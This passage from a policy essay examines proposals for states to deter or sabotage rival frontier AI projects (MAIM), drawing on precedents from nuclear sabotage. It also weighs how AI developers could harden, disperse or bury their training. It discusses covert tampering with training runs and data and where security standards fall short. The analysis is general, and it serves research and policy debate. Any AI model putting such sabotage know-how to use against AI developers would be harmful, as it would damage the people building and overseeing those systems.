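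His survey also lists programmes that an enemy thought seriously about attacking and then spared. Setting the two groups side by side gives a striking result:

| | Attacked | Considered, then spared |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Built nuclear weapons | None known | All six |

*The grouping follows Fuhrmann's cases of attacks on states without nuclear weapons and of strikes considered but not carried out.*

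These cases do not show that attacks prevent bombs, partly because states sometimes consider attacking too late. India had tested a nuclear device ten years before Pakistan considered striking it, and Israel probably had its first crude weapons by the time of Egypt's plan in 1967. Attackers also prefer targets they can destroy. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and that neither was close to a weapon. Programmes like that might well have failed anyway, while those that looked too strong or too well protected to attack were the likeliest to succeed.

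The choice of targets could also bias the evidence the other way. States tend to attack hostile autocracies they have already fought, and such governments have more reason than most to want a bomb and to respond to an attack by working harder. A milder government might give up. Four programmes are too few to show which bias is larger.

Neither study offers much evidence about covert sabotage. Kreps and Fuhrmann define an attack as a state's use of force against facilities to delay a bomb. This definition includes the commando raid at Vemork but excludes the killing of scientists and the planting of faulty parts. Fuhrmann's survey mentions neither the explosion at La Seyne nor Stuxnet, and it doesn't cover Egypt's rockets because they were not a nuclear programme.

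Covert sabotage would also be harder to count than air strikes. Everybody can see a bombed reactor, but if a government abandoned a project because hidden sabotage had made it look hopeless, historians would probably blame bad engineering. The count would then miss the most complete successes, along with the operations that did no damage anyone noticed.

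## Proposals to sabotage AI projects, and the objection that targets adapt

The programmes described so far could all have produced weapons or the means of delivering them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will come to treat the most advanced AI projects the same way. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

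"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that nobody could counter, or might lose control of it, and its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. The paper predicts that those rivals would sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. If states know this, the prospect should deter them from making the bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

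The proposal's main aim is to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help, each generation designing the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, argues that a state that managed this could turn a lead of a few months into one its rivals would never close.

### From spying to bombing

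Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of escalating measures against a threatening AI project. A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then try covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil the training of a model so that the finished system performs poorly. If that failed, it could mount overt cyberattacks, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

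Proposals to sabotage AI projects compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet. Stuxnet is a good precedent for getting into a protected plant unnoticed, but a weaker one for stopping a programme, because it probably delayed Iran's by only a few months, if at all.

MAIM's proponents argue that it is already the default because AI projects are so exposed, and that it needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

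In 2026, Iran's retaliation for the February attack included strikes on three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. These were open attacks in a war, and Iranian state media said the data centre in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes show that data centres can be hit, but not that any state is ready to attack one to stop an AI project.

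Hendrycks and colleagues say that their paper on MAIM describes deterrence and does not advocate attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether the paper is a prediction or a recommendation, and a commenter who defended MAIM below their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. Anyone predicting what states will do has to account for how targets will protect themselves, but someone recommending a policy can ask targets not to, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

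### Asking targets to stay vulnerable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country able to shield itself might be tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both stayed exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They think that fortifying a very large data centre would be prohibitively difficult, but that even rumours of an attempt could alarm a rival.

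Consistent with this, they recommend protecting AI models well enough to stop terrorist groups, but not the most capable state programmes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state more bluntly that security in the main projects has to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of non-state actors, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. They list whether projects will have that level of security as an open question.

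Security that stops criminals but not foreign intelligence services would be difficult to aim for, because many protective measures, such as vetting staff and isolating networks, hinder both. An intelligence service has more money and patience, so it can get past some defenses that would stop a criminal gang. But a company cannot easily tell whether its own defenses are in that range, and criminals become more capable over time.

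The treaty analogy also fits burial much better than it fits the hardening that matters against covert sabotage. Satellites can detect tunnelling, as they could detect missile defence sites, but not a company vetting its employees more carefully or restricting who can change its software. Two states could therefore keep an understanding not to build data centres underground while their AI projects became steadily harder to sabotage covertly. That would leave only open sabotage, which is higher on the escalation ladder.

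The commenter who defended MAIM would go further than the paper's understandings on fortification and have states deliberately preserve mutual vulnerability, even if technology erodes it. States could, for instance, agree to keep their AI chips concentrated in a few places and to disclose how many they have and what the chips are doing. A state could also impose some of this on its own by threatening to attack any rival that started building a large underground data centre.

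A state would accept these limits only if its rival did too, but the state in the lead would give up more. Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States is ahead of China. By staying vulnerable, the United States would then give up a chance of decisive victory, while China would give up a smaller chance and gain a way to hold the United States back. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States may not want this bargain, and that American politicians might portray accepting it as giving in to blackmail.

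### How targets could adapt

Wildeford and Delaney object partly on the practical ground that cyberattacks might not stop a project for good. Its owners could rebuild a destroyed data centre or train the model elsewhere. Newer methods may let developers spread training over several sites, and a sufficiently motivated military project might build underground. Nuclear programmes have responded in similar ways. Iran replaced its centrifuges and moved centrifuge assembly inside a mountain, and Iraq dispersed its plants.

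They also describe a strategy that a state could adopt before any attack. It could harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for rivals to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attacker. They admit that this is risky, but say it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on what would provoke an attack.

The threat of retaliation has the least precedent in the historical cases. Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten their attackers with retaliation on the scale available to the United States or China. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that could protect its data centres with such threats would not need to bury them. The commenter defending MAIM calls these threats "effective hardening" and considers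 them plausible but destabilising.

Barnett and Scher raise the problem of repetition. They ask whether the number of usable methods might fall towards zero as each side uses them up and strengthens its defences. A method that has worked once may not work again, because the target investigates the damage and closes the gap. Suppose that the first attack delays a project by *d* months and that each further attack achieves a fraction *r* of the one before. However many attacks follow, the total delay cannot exceed:

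total delay = d / (1 − r)

If the first attack delays the project by three months and each later attack causes half the delay of the one before, the total delay can never exceed six months. If each causes 90 percent of the previous delay, the limit is 30 months. To hold a rival back indefinitely, the attacker would have to find new methods as fast as the target blocks the old ones.

Vemork and Osirak give this objection some support. In both cases the attackers escalated to bombing because they thought that lesser measures were no longer enough. Iran is a partial counterexample, since saboteurs struck its nuclear facilities three times between July 2020 and June 2021, years after Stuxnet had alerted it to the threat. However, they hit a different building each time and apparently did not always use the same means, which suggests that an attacker with good intelligence can replace its methods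 for a while.

Barnett and Scher cite Iran, North Korea and wartime Germany as precedents for states sabotaging one another's military technology. They also say such sabotage has typically happened in wartime, although two of their three examples took place in peacetime. The examples show that states are willing to attempt sabotage, but they are much weaker evidence that it works, particularly in the case of North Korea, where nobody has established that sabotage caused the missile failures.

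If an attacker's spies and saboteurs rely on the same access to a project, using that access to cause damage also risks exposing it. The attacker would then know less about the project when it most needed to know whether the attack had worked.

### Seeing the danger in time

Deterrence of this kind fails if a rival cannot tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A sudden advance could also catch a state by surprise.

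Barnett and Scher state the condition in terms of breakout time, which they define as the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Its rivals have to detect the advance and respond within that time. Training a new model from scratch takes many thousands of chips, so an attempt might be fairly easy to notice. If a state could instead reach a dangerous level by training a model it already had a little further, its rivals might have almost no warning.

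David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could take days to weeks, which would make it useless as a trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both figures are forecasts. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if Abecassis is right, states could use the transparency arrangements that MAIM recommends to agree on earlier triggers with a wider margin of safety.

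That answer relies more on cooperation than on sabotage. Barnett and Scher make similar suggestions, including monitoring arrangements like the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over one another's territory, and a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Countries could also dismantle data centres and chip factories to lengthen breakout times. Barnett and Scher observe that the result would resemble their preferred scenario, in which countries monitor AI activities closely and can halt the dangerous ones. A state that had agreed to all this would have much less need to sabotage its rivals, though the ability to do so might help enforce the agreement.

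Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven conditions. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, clear sight of the danger, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including the condition that attacks on AI projects would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival can finish. Their reply deals with attribution, since a state that strikes first doesn't need to know who attacked it. It does little about red lines and visibility, which a state that intends to act first needs at least as much as one that threatens retaliation.

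Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold. But an attack on a power grid is easy to recognize, whereas a company that gradually hands more of its research to AI systems may not know that it has crossed a rival's line, especially if it did so for ordinary commercial reasons.

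### Threatening sabotage and carrying it out

The Iranian cases involve actual sabotage. Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021 followed an explosion, so it cannot show how Iran would have responded to the mere possibility of one. If MAIM succeeded completely, nobody would carry out any sabotage, and targets would have nothing to repair or retaliate against. MAIM's defenders can fairly say that the historical cases do not test that situation.

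There is some evidence that threats, like attacks, can cause a programme both to hold back and to harden. Iran did both within a few years. Fear of military attack was one reason it halted its dedicated weapons programme in 2003, but it also told the IAEA that threats of attack had led it to look for the protected site that became Fordow.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a credible threat might still fail to deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting a project would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state would lose its programme either way. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not do enough harm to a determined rival.

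Suppose that finishing first is worth V to a state, that trying costs k, that rivals would stop the project with probability p, and that being stopped brings some further punishment c. If giving up is worth nothing, the state is deterred when the expected value of trying is below zero:

(1 − p)V − k − pc < 0

Without further punishment, a state that values success at 100 and must spend 10 on an attempt is deterred only if its rivals are more than 90 percent likely to stop it. The table shows how much punishment the rivals would have to add if the state made itself harder to stop.

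| Chance that rivals stop the project (p) | Further punishment (c) needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 25% | 260 |

*V = 100 and k = 10, in the same arbitrary units. The figures illustrate the argument and estimate nothing.*

Modest hardening therefore requires a much larger threat, which may not be believable. This is the strongest link between the objection that targets adapt and the objection that MAIM would not deter. The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. If it expects its rival to carry on anyway, giving up means being dominated, so it has even more reason to try.

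Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing a project. A rival that hardened itself would have to divert money and effort from research, even if nobody attacked it. This raises k in the equation, the same security burden that slowed the target in the calculation of net delay. Hardening would also show other states that the rival had "belligerent intentions", and they could then justifiably consider stronger measures, raising c. A threat tied to the riskiest methods might persuade a rival to choose safer ones while continuing its work.

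The argument about cost is sound, but its force depends on how expensive the protection is. The argument about intentions is weaker, because a company has many innocent reasons to protect its models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities, designed to protect models from advanced state adversaries, for uses such as emergency response. These would run finished models, not train new ones, but a foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell the difference from outside. States that took such protection as a sign of aggression would be alarmed by a measure that security experts recommend to everyone.

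Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American preemption of Iran's nuclear development, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. But the threat of attack had for years failed to deter Iran from continuing its programme. The comparison is also discouraging because MAIM relies on seeing what rivals are doing, and inspectors lost access to the bombed Iranian sites and had still not regained it in late 2026.

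Their broader reply is that much of this criticism applies to the race for superintelligence itself. States with poor information might attack early or by mistake even if no one had proposed MAIM, and clear communication would make this less likely. That is a reasonable defence of talking about red lines and escalation, but it doesn't show that states should leave their own projects exposed. Critics can reject that recommendation and still accept the rest.

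MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees with the proposal that states will not remain passive while a rival develops such systems, but concludes that its current form does not meet the established conditions for stable deterrence.

### Sabotage that passes for a bug

Training a large AI model means adjusting a huge quantity of numbers over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Developers who see a disappointing model may look for an ordinary fault. Sabotage appeals to an attacker because it can slow a rival with little diplomatic risk.

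If the developers never notice the sabotage, they have no reason to harden anything or to retaliate. They may also abandon a method that would have worked, as in the game-theoretic model of hidden sabotage described earlier. But an attack they do not know is possible cannot deter them. This makes it hard to combine hidden sabotage with deterrence, which requires a rival to expect sabotage. A rival that expects it will consider it as a possible cause of its own failures.

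Suppose developers think a new method has an even chance of being sound. A training run succeeds 80 percent of the time with a sound method and 20 percent of the time with an unsound one. If the run fails, how confident they remain in the method depends on how likely they think it is that saboteurs ruined the run, since a sabotaged run would have failed with either kind of method.

| Suspected chance that saboteurs ruined the run | Confidence in the method after the failure |
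|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

*Calculated with Bayes' rule from the assumptions above.*

Developers who don't suspect sabotage lose most of their confidence in a method after a failed training run, and may well drop it. Developers who think sabotage is as likely as not still have 40 percent confidence in the method, and might run the training again with better security. By announcing that rivals will sabotage threatening projects, advocates of MAIM make each secret act of sabotage less discouraging to developers.

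If the developers discovered the sabotage some time later, as in the last row, they would learn that the failure was not evidence against the approach they had rejected, and they could return to it. They would also have to check their other recent work for tampering, which might take months, and they would know how the saboteurs had got in. The net delay would depend on whether they had learned anything useful while pursuing the wrong approach. Iran's experience offers only limited guidance here, because its engineers used the same type of centrifuge throughout and never had to decide whether to revive one they had discarded.

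Suspicion is also dangerous when there has been no sabotage. Complex training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and developers in a state that expected attacks might blame a rival for a genuine fault. After the Musudan failures, North Korea reportedly began searching for foreign saboteurs. If a government with nuclear weapons wrongly blamed sabotage for the failure of an important AI project, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. American officials could not tell whether they had caused North Korea's missiles to fail, and an intelligence service that had sabotaged an AI project might not know whether it had spoiled a model or the model was simply bad.

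A company might also notice an intrusion and not disclose it. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, most AI companies do not have to report such incidents. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. The breach was not sabotage, but a company that discovered tampering with its training run might make the same choice. It could then improve its security without its government knowing, and there would be no diplomatic response for historians or rival states to observe.

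Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an early act of escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed, and that sabotage deters whether or not anybody can attribute it. The risk of anonymous sabotage may make a government more cautious in general, but to change a particular kind of conduct, the target has to recognise the sabotage and work out what provoked it. An unexplained failure in a data centre reveals neither the sabotage nor what provoked it, and an attacker that explained it would lose some of its concealment.

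### Proposals to withstand attack

Some newer proposals instead hold that AI projects should be able to survive interference. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disrupting American progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Karl Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM in 2025. Another, Mazarr, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

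Both sides of this argument can appeal to the Cold War. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept the superpowers exposed to each other's missiles. But the superpowers also put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, so that their forces could survive an attack and neither side had to fire first for fear of losing them. Nuclear stability relied on both exposed cities and protected weapons. An AI project is hard to fit into this scheme because it may be both something a country wants to protect, like a city, and something its rivals fear, like a weapon.

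Resilience would lower the value of sabotage, since an attacker gains less if it expects its target to recover quickly. It would also make it harder to stop a project that was about to lose control of its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues see that danger as a reason to intervene even if the project's government has no hostile plans. Barnett and Scher take the danger at least as seriously, but in their judgment a regime of threatened sabotage would still carry a high risk of war and a moderate risk of losing control. A reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely would have less reason to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

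## Whether AI projects can be hardened, dispersed or hidden

Critics of MAIM expect threatened AI projects to protect themselves, much as Iran protected its enrichment programme. Whether they can depends on the method. Keeping intruders out, spreading computers over many sites and concealing the work differ greatly in cost and speed, and doing one can make another harder.

### Five levels of security

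Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. For the most capable models, the weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for AI developers, based on the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
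| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic criminals | Good industry practice throughout the company |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Few people can reach the weights, and only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage; limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
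| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

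Outsiders can only estimate how secure the laboratories are, because companies keep the details private. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5, the highest level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, rates the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

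That rating may be generous. The commentary lists three lapses in the spring of 2026 at Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed the company's Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of another product. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model itself. A company at SL3 is supposed to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

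Anthropic had also adopted an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run on certain machines. It had limited how much data could leave its network, but had not built the limit into hardware, which SL4 requires. A company can therefore be at a higher level in one area than in another. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, which suggests that a saboteur would care mainly about the company's weakest area.

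For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. These experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. They apparently doubt that companies can stop a determined state by themselves. The top ten also included chips that protect a model's weights while it is running and a tamper-resistant module to store them. RAND had called for much the same hardware in 2024. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations.

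### Keeping out thieves and keeping out saboteurs

RAND's levels are an imperfect guide to sabotage because they cover only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out tampering and loss. Vetting staff and guarding buildings help against both thieves and saboteurs, but some of the best defences against theft do little against sabotage. For example, a strict limit on the data leaving a building will stop someone from copying terabytes of weights, but not from corrupting them if they are already inside the network.

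*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, covers sabotage as well as theft and assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would require the developer to disconnect its network from all outside networks. Similar isolation did not keep Stuxnet out of Natanz, and an AI project is harder to isolate than an enrichment plant because developers continually bring in enormous quantities of text and other data from outside.

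The draft treats training data as a supply that could arrive contaminated, like a faulty machine part. Developers would hold it in a separate area until software and human reviewers had checked it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and they list whether better ones are possible as an open question. This is the weakest part of the case that an AI project can harden itself against covert sabotage, because developers cannot stop taking in data.

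### What the protection costs

According to RAND, moving from SL3 to SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the earlier steps. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running, so if a vital machine failed inside the isolated network, engineers could not connect an outside device to find the fault.

Under the draft standard, developers would have to test and cryptographically sign any code before it ran on systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. This could slow researchers considerably, because they change their code constantly. The draft limits the delay by allowing experiments that don't need those weights to run in a less restricted part of the network.

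Thiergart also gave reasons in her talk to expect that tight security would cause serious staffing problems. American security clearances take too long for the industry, she said, and the strict division of information that intelligence agencies use would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Companies also rely on many foreign engineers whom they could not replace, and few of the best engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The task force is therefore trying to adapt government methods instead of copying them.

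These costs make up the security cost *h* in the calculation of net delay, and its size is very uncertain. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures they expected to hurt productivity, such as limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Some thought this essential, and others thought it unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better software for using the weights without copying them would ease the conflict. If so, *h* would be lower for a project that had invested in such software before it was attacked.

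Some protection takes years to put in place, however much a laboratory spends. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This assumes that they have ordered suitable buildings and hardware years ahead. The draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that designing a new security feature into a chip takes years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for a large and secure new data centre, likewise warns that security cannot be added later.

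A developer that began hardening only after discovering sabotage could therefore tighten permissions, staff vetting and code review within months, but it would wait years for better chips and buildings, which it might need sooner. Thiergart and colleagues consider a laboratory close to fully automating its own research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

### Going underground

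Proponents of MAIM estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that moving AI development underground would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the sites are too large and give off too much heat.

Heat is a stronger reason than size, because mining companies dig spaces larger than the racks of the largest AI data centre would need. The largest in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 946 megawatts. If a rack of modern AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts, that power would supply some 7,000 racks. At five square metres each, including the aisles, they would take up about 36,000 square metres, or five football pitches.

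Nearly all of the 946 megawatts turns into heat, which has to leave the mountain. Removing it with water that warmed by 10 degrees would take a flow of about 23 cubic metres a second, roughly a third of the average flow of the Thames above London. Evaporating water instead would take far less, about 34,000 tonnes a day, but would need large cooling equipment in the open. Power would also have to be brought in. An attacker could cut the cables or wreck the cooling plant without touching the buried chips, much as saboteurs stopped the underground plant at Natanz in April 2021 by cutting its electricity.

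Companies already run data centres in former mines and bunkers in Norway and Sweden, some of them cooled with cold water from nearby. Burial is therefore practical on a small scale where a cavity and a source of cooling already exist, but these sites use a small fraction of the power of Colossus 2. Spare transformers, buried cables and several separate cooling systems would make a larger site harder to disable, but engineers could calculate the cost only for a specific location.

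A government that badly wanted buried data centres could probably pay for some of them, since the Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to put almost $1 trillion into data centres worldwide. Time is a bigger obstacle. If an ordinary site takes 18 months to build, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years by the proponents' multiple. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that the chips in a data centre often last only about three years, in which case rivals on the surface would go through at least one full generation of chips before the buried site opened.

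Iran's mountain hall near Natanz is apparently still not operating six years after work began, which suggests that long estimates for tunnelling are realistic. Iran was short of money and equipment, so a richer state could expect to dig faster. But the hall was meant for assembling centrifuges, which needs far less power and cooling than an AI data centre.

Burial would not hide a project either. Satellite analysts followed the digging in Iran from the beginning, and an AI site would also need new power lines and somewhere to release its heat. A state that buried its data centre would reveal the site's importance years before the burial protected it from bombs.

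### After the strikes in the Gulf

The three Amazon data centres that Iran struck in 2026 provided general cloud computing, in which customers rent machines for their own purposes. Cloud companies usually serve a region from several separate data centres, so that customers can carry on in another if one fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut but less well if an attacker hits several sites in the same region. Customers then have to move their work further away.

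A customer that runs a website can move it to another data centre within hours or days if it has kept copies of its data elsewhere. A training run that fills a very large data centre has nowhere to move unless its owner has a comparable one standing idle. But developers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, and any stored far away would survive an air strike on the data centre. The main loss would then be the time needed to find or build replacement computers. A covert saboteur who also spoiled the saved copies could do more lasting harm to the project with far less damage to the building.

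### Why a training run holds together

Spreading the computers over several sites is the obvious way to make such an attack less damaging. The difficulty comes from how developers train a large model:

1. They put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each group a different batch of text.
2. Each group calculates how every number in the model should change in order to predict its batch better. The result, called a gradient, has one entry for each number in the model.
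3. The groups average their gradients, and all of them make the same change, which keeps the copies identical.
4. They repeat this many thousands of times.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips within a group also split the model among themselves and exchange partial results at every layer. This traffic is so heavy and frequent that the chips in a group have to stay close together. The averaging in the third step can happen over longer distances because it comes only once per training step. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a trivial delay for a training step that lasts many seconds, but the amount of data to be sent is a problem.

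Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each entry in the gradient takes two bytes. One exchange of the gradient then involves two terabytes, or 16 terabits. If the chips compute for 20 seconds at each step and wait while their site exchanges data, the share of time they lose depends on the speed of the link and how often they synchronise.

| Sites synchronise | Link of 0.1 terabits a second | 1 terabit a second | 10 terabits a second |
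|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 89% | 44% | 7% |
| Every 10 steps | 44% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Every 100 steps | 7% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Every 500 steps | 1.6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

*Share of time the chips spend waiting. Simple arithmetic from the assumptions above, for illustration.*

One pair of long-distance fibres can carry more than ten terabits a second, so a large company with its own network could already synchronise distant sites at every training step and lose little time. Google reported in 2023 that it had done something similar, training its Gemini Ultra model in sync across several data centres.

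A project without such links can let each site train alone for a while and average the results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site typically takes several hundred steps between exchanges. The copies drift apart in the meantime, so averaging them gives a somewhat worse model than keeping them identical would. The table does not include this quality loss, which tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Developers can also compress what they send, which cuts the waiting further but discards some information.

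In 2024, the company Prime Intellect gave an early public demonstration by training a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. It reported that its chips were busy 83 percent of the time across continents and 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States. A model of that size requires each exchange to carry only a hundredth of the data in the example above, so the demonstration shows that the approach works, but not how much a frontier project would lose by using it.

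Dispersal would help a project survive physical attacks, but how much depends on how often the sites synchronise. If ten sites had to synchronise at every training step, the failure of one would hold up the other nine until engineers reorganised the work. If they synchronised only every few hundred steps, the other nine could carry on, and the project would lose about a tenth of its computing power.

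Dispersal protects much less against covert tampering. All the sites would run the same software, so a flaw planted in it would reach them all. A corrupted contribution from one site would also spread to the rest as soon as they averaged their results, unless the developers checked for it. A project with ten sites has ten sets of staff and suppliers to vet, and a saboteur may need to get past only one of them.

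### Dispersal against hardening

The strictest security conflicts with dispersed training. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave, to stop anyone from sending out a stolen model. But the updates that sites exchange during training are about as large as the model, so a limit low enough to prevent theft would also prevent dispersed training.

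They allow larger transfers only on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried between buildings by courier. They admit that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and suggest one speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Sites would exchange their results on physical media once a day. At 20 seconds a step, each site would take 4,320 steps between exchanges, several times as many as is typical with DiLoCo.

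Their draft leaves open whether encrypted links between distant sites could be made safe enough against a state, which would largely remove the conflict. RAND's framework is consistent with the draft, since even at SL2 it recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems. A project would therefore have to judge whether a bomb destroying a single guarded building is a greater danger than a saboteur getting into one of many dispersed sites.

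### Work that disperses easily

Training a single large model is only part of what an AI project does, and other parts of the work need much less communication.

| Work | What has to pass between sites |
|---|---|
| Running a finished model | A copy of the weights once, then questions and answers |
| Generating training data with a model | New weights from time to time, and text in return |
| Research experiments | Code, data and results |
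| One large training run | Updates as large as the model, again and again |

Running a trained model is the easiest part of an AI project to disperse. Companies already answer their customers' questions from many data centres, since each question is a separate job. Generating training data also splits into separate jobs, in which copies of a model attempt problems or write text for a later model to learn from. A million words take up only a few megabytes, so the results are easy to send between sites, although each site needs a new copy of the weights whenever the model improves. Most research experiments are much smaller than the final training run, and a laboratory can run hundreds of them in different places.

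Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to create more of their value through research inside the company and less through serving customers. An AI system doing research spends much of its time reading, writing code and running tests, which can easily be spread across many sites. The intelligence recursion that MAIM's proponents most want to deter might therefore be easier to disperse than the training of a single enormous model. Not all of it could be dispersed, because the research would eventually involve training a large successor, and some experiments give useful results only at full scale.

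Each extra site would need its own copy of the weights and, under the draft standard, its own enclave. For a project worried about theft, the guards and special buildings might cost more than the fibre linking the sites.

### What outsiders can see

A 946-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes, and nobody can hide that demand from grid operators. Satellites can see the buildings, substations and cooling equipment. According to Fortune (2026), construction can employ thousands of people for many months, and developers look for sites near power plants. Splitting the same capacity across ten sites would leave each with about 95 megawatts, enough to power a small city, and each would still be a large building site.

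Chip purchases provide a second check. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site the size of Colossus 2 holds nearly half a million of them. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips in such numbers, so a government with good sources among the makers or their customers would notice an order of that size, though it might lose track of the chips afterwards. Foreign governments have much less evidence of chips that are smuggled or made domestically.

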